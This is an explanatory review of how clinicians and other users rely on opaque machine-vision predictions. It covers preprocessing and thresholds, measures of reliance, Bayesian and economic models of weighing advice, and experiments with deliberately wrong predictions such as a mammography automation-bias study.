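# Human reliance on opaque machine-vision predictions: information gaps, trust and the adoption of decision-support tools

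## What users of a machine-vision prediction cannot inspect, and how their reliance is measured

Machine-vision decision-support tools analyze an image and give a prediction about it to a person, who makes the final decision. Radiologists use them on chest X-rays, dermatologists on photographs of moles, police officers on faces from security cameras, and factory inspectors on parts on a production line. The prediction is usually just a label, a score, or a box around one region. Most research on how people use these tools comes from medical imaging.

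Most of these tools run on neural networks, models whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that a training program has adjusted using many labelled examples. Nobody can tell from the weights, in terms a radiologist would recognise, why one X-ray scored high and another low. In this sense the model is opaque to its users. Often they also don't know how reliable it is, yet they must decide whether to accept its prediction for each image. Researchers call following a wrong prediction over-reliance and rejecting a correct one under-reliance. Users have only the information shown on screen to guide them, and it leaves out a good deal.

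### One chest X-ray, from file to screen

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes how chest X-rays were prepared for two neural networks. The 3,000 files in one image set stored each pixel in 10 to 16 bits, which allows between 1,024 and 65,536 shades of grey. The researchers' program reduced this to 8 bits, or 256 shades, and shrank every image to 320 by 320 pixels. If an original measured 2,560 pixels a side, each pixel of the smaller image would represent 64 original pixels. Faint differences in density and very fine lines can disappear before the network receives the image. The radiologist looks at the full image and cannot tell from a label or a box that the model used a reduced copy. Some newer models take in more detail. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes a report-writing system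 that uses images 518 pixels on the short side, though these are also reduced to 256 shades of grey.

The network then converts the small image into 14 numbers, one for each finding on a fixed list. A disease that is not on the list gets no number, even if it is clearly visible on the film. Users also cannot see why the network produced each number. One of the two networks cuts the image into 400 square patches and mixes information among them in layer after layer, and tracing that arithmetic by hand would not provide a medical reason for the result.

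A standard function converts each of the 14 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers ran every X-ray through the network twice, once as it was and once mirrored left to right, and averaged the two scores. The user cannot tell whether an average of 0.5 came from two scores of 0.5 or from 0.9 and 0.1. The score also looks like a probability but is not necessarily one. A hospital has to check on its own patients whether 70% of those who score 0.7 have the disease. Designers sometimes convert the score again before showing it. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, showed their participants a "confidence" figure that ran from 0% for a score exactly at the cut-off to 100% for complete certainty. They acknowledge that people may have read a figure near 0% as a very low chance that the AI was right, when it meant that the score was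 close to the cut-off.

The last step is the threshold, the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or a no. The hospital in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* used a commercial tool that scores eight findings from 1 to 100. The maker had fixed the cut-off at 50, and the software drew an overlay on the image only for findings above it. Scores of 2 and 49 were therefore both treated as negative. Even the researchers could not access scores of 50 or below, so they could not test whether another cut-off would have served the hospital better.

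The choice of cut-off determines which errors users will encounter. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* reports that one model had a sensitivity of 97% (the share of abnormal X-rays it caught) and a specificity of 79% (the share of normal ones it cleared) at one cut-off, and 93% and 87% at another. For a tuberculosis screening tool in rural Nigeria, *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* gives a specificity of 62.8% at the maker's default cut-off of 0.5 and 29.8% at 0.3, which some programmes have since adopted. Hospitals can also set cut-offs by patient group. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* describes setting separate cut-offs for inpatients and outpatients by weighing sensitivity against the number of alerts staff would have to handle. A health worker cannot tell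 from the word "positive" which trade-off was chosen.

The output shown to users can contain very little information. The tool Chest-CAD draws boxes around suspicious regions or, if it finds none, displays "No ROI(s) Detected" (ROI means region of interest), according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summary reprinted by the consultancy Innolitics. Another FDA document describes a tool that gives one output for the whole case, which hospitals use to move urgent X-rays up the reading list.

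### Four gaps in what people know

People often call such a model a black box, a term that covers four different kinds of missing information. Users who are given one kind may still lack the other three.

One gap is that users cannot see why the model produced a particular output. Developers mostly try to address this with heat maps, coloured overlays that mark the image regions that most affected the result. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the lower left lung must still guess what about that region mattered.

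A user could do without reasons if she knew how often the tool is right on cases like the one in front of her. But published accuracy figures are averages, which can hide differences between findings, centres and patient groups. The commercial system in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* did best on conspicuous findings such as fractures and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). It did worse on subtle or diffuse ones, and its performance varied from centre to centre. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), a model for enlarged hearts had a similar AUC for patients over and under 40, meaning that its scores separated positive from negative cases about equally well in both groups. But a single cut-off of 0.5 did not suit both groups, because the model caught more of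 the true cases among younger patients and was less accurate on them overall.

The equipment also makes a difference. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, researchers applied a single threshold to breast X-rays from several manufacturers' machines. The software flagged 5.0% of cases from Philips machines and 23.5% from Siemens machines. It would have missed 16 of the 115 cancers that the screening programme had found, 12 of them on Philips machines. These numbers are small, but the overall sensitivity of 83.8% could well have been the wrong figure for a radiologist using a Philips machine to rely on.

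The maker of a machine-vision tool has some of the information that users lack, which economists call an information asymmetry. The maker knows where the training images came from, which cases went wrong in testing and why the threshold was set where it was, while the buyer sees a summary. For one pneumothorax tool, the FDA data that Innolitics reprints list more than 1.5 million training images from three continents and a test on 949 cases from four US hospital network sites. These figures help a buyer judge the scale of the work, but they cannot show how the tool will perform on the buyer's own machines and patients. US rules narrow this gap for some devices. One regulation, also reprinted by Innolitics, requires makers to describe situations in which the device may fail and to break down test results by factors such as imaging equipment.

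Users also have information that the model lacks. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* evaluated a tool meant to recognise normal chest X-rays, which marked 112 of 458 normal images as abnormal. The paper attributes this partly to old rib fractures, small, long-standing nodules and nipple shadows. A radiologist who has last year's film or the patient's history knows that such things need no action, but the software had only the image. In cases like these, the model may have detected something real and the radiologist may still be right to overrule it, even if the model is more accurate on average. How much weight users should give their private information is a question about belief updating, and they can also overrate what they know.

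### Trust, reliance and adoption

The terms "trust", "reliance" and "adoption" recur in research on these tools, and writers often use them interchangeably. Trust is an attitude towards a tool, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. For *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Reliance is what the user does with a given prediction. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to buy a tool, switch it on or keep using it.

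Trust, reliance and adoption can each occur without the others. The hospital with the eight-finding tool had connected it to its image archive to process X-rays automatically, so the tool was adopted regardless of what any physician there thought of it. Chest-CAD lets physicians switch off the overlay in the viewer, so adoption is partly each physician's choice. Schemmer and colleagues describe a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's recommendation because it seems the best option available. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

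A trust questionnaire alone can miss differences in how people use an AI's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which studied text rather than images, found that answers to a questionnaire on trust and willingness to rely accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, some with explanations of the AI's advice and some without. Average trust was nearly identical in the two groups, at 4.40 with explanations and 4.45 without. But when people started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, those with explanations took the advice 39% of the time, against 30% for the others.

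*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, meaning that they follow right advice and reject wrong advice. The participants in 20 of the experiments were lay people or crowd workers, so the review supports conclusions about methods much better than claims about professionals. Still, a survey in which clinicians report high trust in a tool is weak evidence of how they use it and no evidence of whether they use it well.

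### Two measures of reliance, and a worked example

The obvious way to measure reliance is to count how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues point out the flaw. If a radiologist would have called the fracture anyway, her agreement with a correct prediction is a coincidence of opinion and reveals nothing about how she handles advice. Their remedy is to have people answer first, then show the prediction, then let them revise. Only cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness count. This yields two measures:

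- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the user switches to the right answer, out of all cases where the user was at first wrong and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the user keeps the right answer, out of all cases where the user was at first right and the AI was wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question about 100 X-rays, and the AI is right on 80 of them.

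| AI's advice | Radiologist's first answer | Final answer | Cases | Final answer agrees with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 55 | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 15 | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | No |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 9 | No |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Yes |

When the AI was right, she was initially wrong 25 times and switched to its answer in 15 of those cases, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. When the AI was wrong, she was initially right 15 times and kept her answer in 9 of those cases, so her relative self-reliance is also 60%. She began with 70 correct answers, gained 15 and lost 6, finishing with 79. The advice improved her score, but she would have scored 80 by always copying the AI.

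Her agreement with the AI rose from 60 cases to 81, but this does not by itself show that she uses the tool better. Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance across a whole set of cases as agreeing with the AI more often than the AI is right. The AI was right in 80 cases, so her reliance is almost ideal by this definition, yet she got 21 answers wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues also derive the range of accuracy that a given rate of agreement allows. In the best case here, she accepts all 80 right answers and one wrong one and overrules the other 19 wrong ones, for 99 correct. In the worst case, she accepts all 20 wrong answers and only 61 right ones, for 61 correct, which is fewer than she would have got alone.

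The two measures do better because they separate useful switches from harmful ones, but they do not replace accuracy. A colleague who copied every prediction would have a relative AI reliance of 100%, a relative self-reliance of zero, and one more correct answer than the radiologist in the example. In this example, the radiologist's accuracy after advice is 70 + 25*a* − 15(1 − *s*), where *a* is her relative AI reliance and *s* her relative self-reliance. If the two rates are equal, she is more accurate than the AI only when both exceed 62.5%. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when a person with the AI does better than either alone. The participants in their experiment did not reach that standard.

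Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 physicians written dermatology questions and advice from a language model. The physicians adopted right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong (relative AI reliance) and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right (relative self-reliance). Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, only 171 of the 736 decisions counted towards relative AI reliance and 48 towards relative self-reliance, so the 95% confidence interval for the latter runs from 51% to 78%. Relative self-reliance is the measure of most interest for safety, but it can be calculated only from cases where the AI gives wrong advice, and there are fewer such cases when the AI is more accurate.

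Researchers also disagree about whether to collect participants' own answers before showing them the prediction. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did so. Schoeffer and colleagues object that people in many workplaces don't commit to an answer before seeing the prediction, and that committing to one first may make people cling to it. Both objections seem right, but without a first answer, experimenters cannot tell what the prediction changed. They therefore have to choose between a realistic setting and a clean measurement of the prediction's effect.

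### How the answer key changes the result

All the figures so far depend on knowing which answers were right. Researchers determine this using a reference standard, which may be a panel of experts or a better test. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, for example, used CT scans to confirm findings. Changing the reference standard changes the measured reliance, even if users behave the same way.

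In a November 2026 crossover study by Baltay and colleagues, 51 Hungarian secondary-school pupils without medical training each looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with a model's help and once without, 28 days apart. The researchers had chosen the images from a public repository so that the model's predictions matched the repository's labels on 35 of the 50. A radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the images and placed 23 of the 50 in the doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic.

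The pupils' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help when their answers were scored against the repository's labels. On the 27 clear images, scored against the panel's grades, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that the main statistical test could not distinguish from chance. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 doubtful images, where, by the repository's labels, seeing the prediction changed 116 answers from wrong to right and only 26 from right to wrong. Because the model had been trained on the same repository's labels, its predictions moved the pupils' answers on borderline knees towards the repository's conventions, and the scoring counted this as improvement.

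The over-reliance rate also changed. This was the share of all trials with the model in which a pupil's final answer agreed with a wrong prediction. It was 15.6% on all 50 images with the repository's labels. Dropping the 23 doubtful images lowered it to 11.4%, and scoring the remaining 27 by the panel's grades lowered it to 7.8%. The last drop came from five knees that were labelled healthy in the repository but that the panel graded arthritic. The model had predicted arthritis for three of them, so 101 instances of over-reliance became justified agreement. It had predicted a healthy knee for the other two, so 51 instances of justified agreement became over-reliance.

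Keeping the doubtful images and assigning them all to one class changes the over-reliance rate again. If they all count as healthy, the study's counts give a rate of about 14%, mostly from accepting false alarms. If they all count as arthritic, the rate is about 21%, and every instance is a missed disease. The researchers therefore do not treat the direction of the errors as a finding about people.

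The 7.8% figure cannot be taken as the true value, because the panel's members agreed only slightly on the five-grade scale before discussion (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their grades were more severe on average than the repository's. Baltay and colleagues say only that the conclusions shifted between two expert answer keys. Their participants were teenagers, and clinicians might respond to the model quite differently. But the rescoring is arithmetic and would work the same way on a radiologist's answers wherever many of the images are borderline.

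Over-reliance rates also depend on the denominator. The model was wrong on 15 of the 50 images by the repository's labels, so an over-reliance rate of 15.6% of all trials means that the pupils ended up agreeing with about half of its wrong predictions. In the worked example, the radiologist's over-reliance would be 11% by this method, which includes the five cases in which she and the AI were both wrong from the start. By the stricter measure, it would be 40%, because she deferred to the AI in 6 of 15 cases. Both figures are correct, but comparing them without their definitions would be misleading.

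### Measuring influence

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues proposed further measures in *Under what influence* (2026). They define influence as the capacity of a system's output to change a user's decision or the user's confidence in it. Their influence index is the chance-corrected agreement between the AI and the user's final answer, minus the same quantity for the user's first answer. In the worked example, the index is about 0.42 if yes and no are equally common.

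Campagner and colleagues also replace the two reliance shares with odds ratios. Automation bias usually means a tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. They use the term more narrowly, for the odds of giving up a right answer after wrong advice relative to the odds of keeping it. Self-anchoring bias is the odds of keeping a wrong answer after right advice relative to the odds of giving it up. A value well above 1 on either ratio indicates a problem. The radiologist in the example would score about 0.6 on both.

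The researchers applied the measures to four earlier experiments with medical images and heart traces. They report 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, though the group sizes they describe add up to 314 clinicians.

| Task | Clinicians | Final agreement with AI | Influence index | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | 71% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 6.94 |
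| Spine X-ray | 7 | 72% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Endoscopy video | 274 | 81% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.90 |

The first two rows show why reliance should be measured by more than agreement with the AI. The radiologists reading knee MRIs and the orthopaedists reading spine X-rays agreed with the AI almost equally often, but the radiologists changed their answer after only 6% of its suggestions, compared with 24% for the orthopaedists. The radiologists and the simulated AI mostly agreed because both were usually right, the radiologists 79% of the time unaided and the AI 80% of the time. When the radiologists were wrong and the AI was right, they usually stayed with their own answer.

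Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The X-ray row is based on seven people and 12 images. The MRI group's influence index is zero in the pooled results but between 0.03 and 0.18 in every subgroup that Campagner and colleagues report, so "little influence" is a safer reading than "none".

Their composite score for appropriate reliance has a different problem. When the user and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the user's confidence rises. A radiologist who was already certain cannot become more confident, so her correct, confirmed answer counts against her. The chance correction assumes that confidence always rises or falls, which by construction pushes readers whose confidence stays the same below "chance". This may explain part of the MRI group's low scores, 0.28 for appropriate reliance and −0.59 after the correction. The self-anchoring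 ratio does not depend on confidence, so it is better evidence that these radiologists did not use good advice.

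## Theory: how a user should weigh advice that cannot be checked

Reliance measures record whether a radiologist followed correct advice and resisted wrong advice. They do not show how much she should have changed her judgment, given what she knew at the time. Some models address this by treating the prediction as evidence to combine with her own reading. Others treat the tool as a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge, or treat checking as work that people do only when the benefit justifies the effort.

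### Combining a prediction with one's own reading

Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, and a tool then flags the film. Bayes' rule is the standard way to update her estimate on this new evidence. It requires the flag's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a film when pneumonia is present than when it is absent. She converts 30% to odds (0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43), multiplies by the ratio and converts the result back to a probability.

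For a yes-or-no output, the ratio for a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. For the X-ray model with two cut-offs described earlier, it would be 4.6 at the more sensitive cut-off and 7.2 at the other. If she took these ratios at face value, her estimate would rise from 30% to 66% or 75%, respectively.

People do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. To describe how they depart from it, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, adapt a formula from the economist David Grether:

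log(odds after advice) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's signal) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

When *b* = *d* = 1 and the likelihood ratio is correct, this is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. A user whose *b* is smaller than her *d* under-weights the AI relative to her own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They reserve "automation bias" for the opposite case, where *b* is larger than *d*.

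A user can also apply the wrong likelihood ratio. The radiologist and the tool have read the same image, so if she has already noticed the haze that produced the high score, the score largely repeats evidence she has counted. Suppose the ratio is 4 for someone who knows nothing about the image, but only 1.5 for someone who has already read it as she has. Her estimate would rise from 30% to 63% if she treated the two readings as independent, but only to 39% if she allowed for the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues call ignoring the overlap "signal dependence neglect".

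Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that a perfect reasoner who could extract everything the image reveals about the disease would gain nothing from a prediction computed from that image. This is the limiting case of this overlap, where the ratio is always 1. Real radiologists miss things, so the prediction is useful to them, though usually less useful than one would expect from the tool's accuracy figures.

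### Why one error is harmless and the other is not

The radiologist's beliefs matter because they guide her decisions. She should act when her odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If she thinks both are equally bad, she should act when her probability is above 50%.

Suppose she allows for the overlap but gives the AI half the weight she should (*b* = 0.5, *d* = 1). She moves from 30% to 34% instead of 39%. Whenever this smaller move takes her across her threshold, the full move would have too, so she changes a decision only when a perfect reasoner would also have changed it. She loses part of the benefit, but on average she does no worse than without the AI.

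The proof assumes that she gives her own reading full weight. If seeing any AI output makes her discount that reading, so that *d* = 0.5, a signal carrying no information (a ratio of 1) raises her estimate from 30% to 40%. If her threshold is one in three, she then orders a follow-up scan for no reason. Over-weighting the AI can also do harm. With *b* = 3 and *d* = 1, the weak signal with a ratio of 1.5 raises her estimate to 59%.

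Ignoring the overlap can do harm whatever the weights. In the first example, it raised her estimate to 63%, across a 50% threshold that she should not have crossed. It can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. For example, if 15% of patients have a finding and a tool gives one patient a well-calibrated score of 40%, that score raises the odds 3.8-fold for someone who knows only the 15% base rate. A radiologist who was already at 45% and treats the score as independent evidence goes to 76%. But among films that look this suspicious to her, a score as low as 40% may be more common in patients without the finding than in those with it, in which case she should have lowered her estimate.

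Middling scores are therefore the dangerous ones, and Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions made radiologists' assessments worse when the AI was uncertain. They estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, with the radiologists behaving as if the two readings were independent. With these weights, the two errors partly cancel in the examples here. The radiologist at 30% ends at 40%, almost exactly where she should be. The one at 45% ends at 54%, which is still a move in the wrong direction but a much smaller one than a move to 76%. Training that persuaded radiologists to give the AI more weight, without teaching them about overlap, could make their decisions worse.

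The formula requires a ratio that a working radiologist is not given. The correct ratio depends on what she has already seen in the film, so it differs between readers and between images. Agarwal and colleagues had to estimate it statistically from 11,420 pairs of assessments made with and without the AI. They also had to assume that the probabilities radiologists reported captured whatever their readings shared with the AI's. The formula is therefore better suited to diagnosing errors across many cases than to preventing an error in a single case.

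Even a person who weighs advice perfectly will follow some wrong predictions, and the usual definition of over-reliance includes every such case. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and proposes a strategy-graded alternative, under which deferring is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, deferring when unsure is appropriate even in the rare case where the AI is wrong. This standard is fairer to users, but to apply it an experimenter must work out what the user should have expected, which depends on the chosen model of belief.

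### Choosing among tools of unknown quality

So far we have assumed that the user knows how good the tool is, at least on average, but a buyer may not. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers offer the price of an average car, and owners of good cars decline to sell.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI tools. Users earn 30 coins for each question answered correctly. Working alone, they are right about 55% of the time and earn an average of about 16.5 coins a question. A good tool is right 90% of the time (27 coins) and a bad one 15% (4.5 coins). If 60% of the tools are bad and users cannot tell which, handing a question to a random tool earns an average of 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins. A sensible user therefore works alone, even though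 40% of the tools are much more accurate than she is.

Now suppose that tools can carry a badge for high measured accuracy. Every good tool earns it, and so does a third of the bad ones, because they do well in testing but were built on poor data and fail elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a tool with a badge is good is

0.4 × 1 / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ⅓) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 67%.

In a market of ten tools, all four good ones and two of the six bad ones carry the badge, so a tool without a badge is certain to be bad. One in three badged tools is also bad, but handing a question to a badged tool is still worth 19.5 coins. The badge turns an expected loss of 3 coins into an expected gain of 3, so the sensible user now relies on a badged tool.

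Erlei and colleagues also print payoffs for markets where 30% or 90% of tools are bad, but these do not follow from their stated parameters. A recalculation from those parameters shows that a user should rely on an unlabelled tool only if fewer than about 47% of tools are bad, and on a badged tool only if fewer than about 72% are.

These figures assume fixed prices. If prices can move, buyers will pay at most 13.5 coins for an unlabelled tool. If a good tool costs its maker 15 coins to provide, the maker will withdraw it. The share of bad tools then rises and buyers offer still less, until only bad tools remain. Makers of good tools could prevent this by publishing results that anyone can verify, after which buyers would treat a lack of published results as a bad sign. Erlei and colleagues note that real sellers often disclose selectively, delay bad news or hide it in complex information.

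The size of the problem depends largely on how bad the bad tools are. A tool that is right 15% of the time on a yes-or-no question would be very useful to anyone who knew to reverse its answers, and few products on sale can be that bad. If the bad tools were right half the time, an unlabelled tool would be worth 19.8 coins, and a user who is right 55% of the time should rely on it. A professional who is right 80% of the time earns 24 coins alone and should decline even a tool with a badge, which is worth 23. Experts may therefore be right to set aside a tool that helps novices.

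Medical tools fit the model imperfectly in two other respects. First, Akerlof's buyer discovers a bad car by driving it, but a radiology department that rarely learns which of its normal readings were wrong may never discover that a tool is bad. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) deals with a similar problem in services such as car repair, whose customers often cannot judge the quality even afterwards. Second, the model sorts tools into good and bad, but the mammography software described earlier flagged very different shares of women on different manufacturers' machines. Even the maker may not know how its tool will perform on a buyer's equipment.

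### What an overseer can learn from an explanation

A hospital or regulator might demand an explanation of the model instead of a badge. Economists analyse such oversight as a principal-agent problem, in which the principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that the principal can still know less than the agent after the task is done, because direct monitoring is expensive and performance metrics can mislead.

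Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, present a theory in which a principal oversees a prediction model built by an agent with somewhat different interests. An insurer, for example, may worry that a hospital's model overstates the risk of heart attack and so leads to needless tests. The principal cannot understand the whole model and sees only a simple description of it in terms of a few variables.

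An overseer could allow only models simple enough to understand completely. Blattner and colleagues show that this gives up too much accuracy unless her interests and those of the agent who builds the model are far apart, or a simple model predicts almost as well. If she allows complex models, she could ask for the description that best summarises the model's average behaviour, which many explanation tools aim to provide. This is generally inefficient, because the description uses its few variables on matters over which she and the agent agree. A description aimed at the suspected conflict does better, though not as well as full knowledge would.

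The test used credit records. A lender free to choose any model would have approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Oversight through a general-purpose description cut the gap to 0.9 points, and oversight through a targeted description cut it to almost zero. Restricting the lender to a simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point, and the simple model predicted repayment considerably worse.

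The theory is less useful to the person reading an image, because it concerns rules for a whole model and a radiologist has to decide about one film. It also requires the principal to know what to look for, which is harder with an X-ray, a grid of pixels, than with credit records, which have named variables. For a hospital buying an X-ray tool, the nearest equivalent to a targeted description might be a table of false alarms by scanner and patient group, from which it would learn more about its own risks than from a collection of typical heat maps.

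### When checking is worth the effort

A user who doubts a prediction can examine the image again. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of doing so, not necessarily consciously, and that over-reliance is often the result of this choice. In its simplest form, a person checks when

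chance the prediction is wrong × chance the check reveals it × value of avoiding the error > effort of checking.

Suppose a tool is wrong on 5% of films and a two-minute check catches 60% of its errors. The radiologist then prevents about one error for every 33 checks, or 67 minutes of work. If an explanation cuts the check to 30 seconds, preventing an error takes 17 minutes. If the tool improves until it is wrong on only 1% of films, preventing an error with the two-minute check takes more than five hours. A user who stops checking a very accurate tool may therefore be using her time sensibly, even though she will accept nearly all of its mistakes.

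In this account, explanations matter only by changing how much effort it takes to check the advice. An explanation that takes as long to assess as the original task changes nothing, which may be why so many experiments have found no benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on 731 people using mazes, which need no expertise and can be made any size. Participants chose which of four exits was the true one, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. The drawn path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but made no difference in small and medium ones. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when correct answers paid more.

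Fok and Weld draw the stricter conclusion that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze does this, because following it is much quicker than finding it, but most explanations of image predictions do not. If a lung-cancer model's heat map highlights a speck outside the lung, the radiologist has reason to doubt the diagnosis, but it may still be right, so she must read the scan from scratch. The diagnosis may also be wrong even when the map highlights a plausible shadow. Their table of published experiments includes five in which people with an AI clearly outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. All five used explanations that Fok and Weld themselves classed as verifiable, and none involved medical images, so the table is more an illustration of the theory than a test of it.

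Even in a maze, verification works in only one direction. If the AI's path crosses a wall, its reasoning failed, but another path may still exist. Similarly, a radiologist can check a box around a suspected fracture by looking inside it, but she can check "no finding" only by reading the whole film.

Guo and colleagues argue that explanations need not verify the answer. Because a tool computes its explanation from the image and the prediction, the explanation adds no information for a perfect reasoner who has both. It can help real people only by making information easier to extract, which need not amount to proof. In their chest X-ray example, a perfect reasoner deciding on biopsies could score about a quarter higher by using the patient's data than by ignoring them. Heat-map-style explanations and similar past cases added little on their own to the decisions that Guo and colleagues inferred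 from radiologists' reports. Almost all the possible gain would come from extracting more information from the patient's data. In practice, this view is close to Fok and Weld's. A mark that draws attention to a faint nodule proves nothing by itself, but it makes the nodule easier to find and judge, which is close to what Fok and Weld mean by verification.

The user's estimate of the tool's reliability also changes with experience. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, models it as a weighted average of what people were told and what they have seen. If a user is told that a tool is right 90% of the time, gives that statement the weight of 20 cases, and then sees 30 correct predictions in a row, her estimate rises to (18 + 30) / 50 = 96%. In the model, she then checks less often, unless she cannot complete the task by copying the answer. Trattner has so far only simulated the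 model, for judgments about written claims, and it assumes that people learn the right answer after every case. Radiologists often do not, so a warning about errors or an undeserved reputation for accuracy might influence them for longer.

### Predictions that experiments can test

- If users merely under-weight the AI, its advice should not reduce their average accuracy at any level of its score. If they ignore the overlap, it should do so at some levels, most likely the middling ones. An overall average can hide this, so experimenters need to report results by score.
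- An accuracy label should steer people towards better tools, and where bad tools are common it should also persuade more people to use one. Erlei and colleagues found the first effect but not the second.
- Over-reliance should rise with the difficulty of the task and the accuracy of the tool, and fall when errors cost the user more. An explanation should reduce it only if it shortens the check. If explanations simply make a tool more persuasive, people should follow both right and wrong predictions more often, however long the check takes.
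- Tools that mark suspicious regions should leave users better at catching false alarms than at catching misses.
- Telling users truthfully that a tool is highly accurate should improve decisions if they only combine evidence, because they can then weight it properly. If they also decide whether to look carefully, the same statement could make them check less and accept more of its errors. An experiment can separate the two effects by requiring half the participants to examine every image before answering.

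## Experiments with deliberately wrong predictions

A tool that errs on 5% of images makes only two or three wrong predictions in a session of 50, too few to show how a user handles them. Experimenters therefore raise the number, either by inventing predictions and presenting them as an AI's or by running a real tool on many images and selecting the ones it got wrong.

The meaning of the results depends on which answers are compared. When the same people also read the images unaided, the difference between their answers with and without the wrong prediction is an estimate of its effect. When everyone sees predictions throughout, researchers can only compare answers after wrong predictions with answers after correct ones. That difference adds the harm of wrong predictions to the benefit of correct ones.

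### An invented mammography tool

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion that guides what happens to the patient next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the mock tool also had a heat map that the radiologists could switch off. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

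| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers rated two or three of 12 mammograms correctly, and very experienced readers about five. When the suggested category was too high, a "degree of bias" score averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. The inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

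These figures compare readers' accuracy with right advice, about 80%, and with wrong advice, about 20%. People often quote the gap as a fall in accuracy, but the comparison includes no unaided readings, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to wrong advice. If inexperienced readers would have rated half the mammograms correctly alone, right advice raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by as much. If they would have rated 75% correctly, nearly the whole gap is harm from wrong advice. Each reader also saw right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, which may not have been equally hard. Wrong advice still very likely did some harm, because 19.8% is roughly the accuracy that picking among five categories at random would give.

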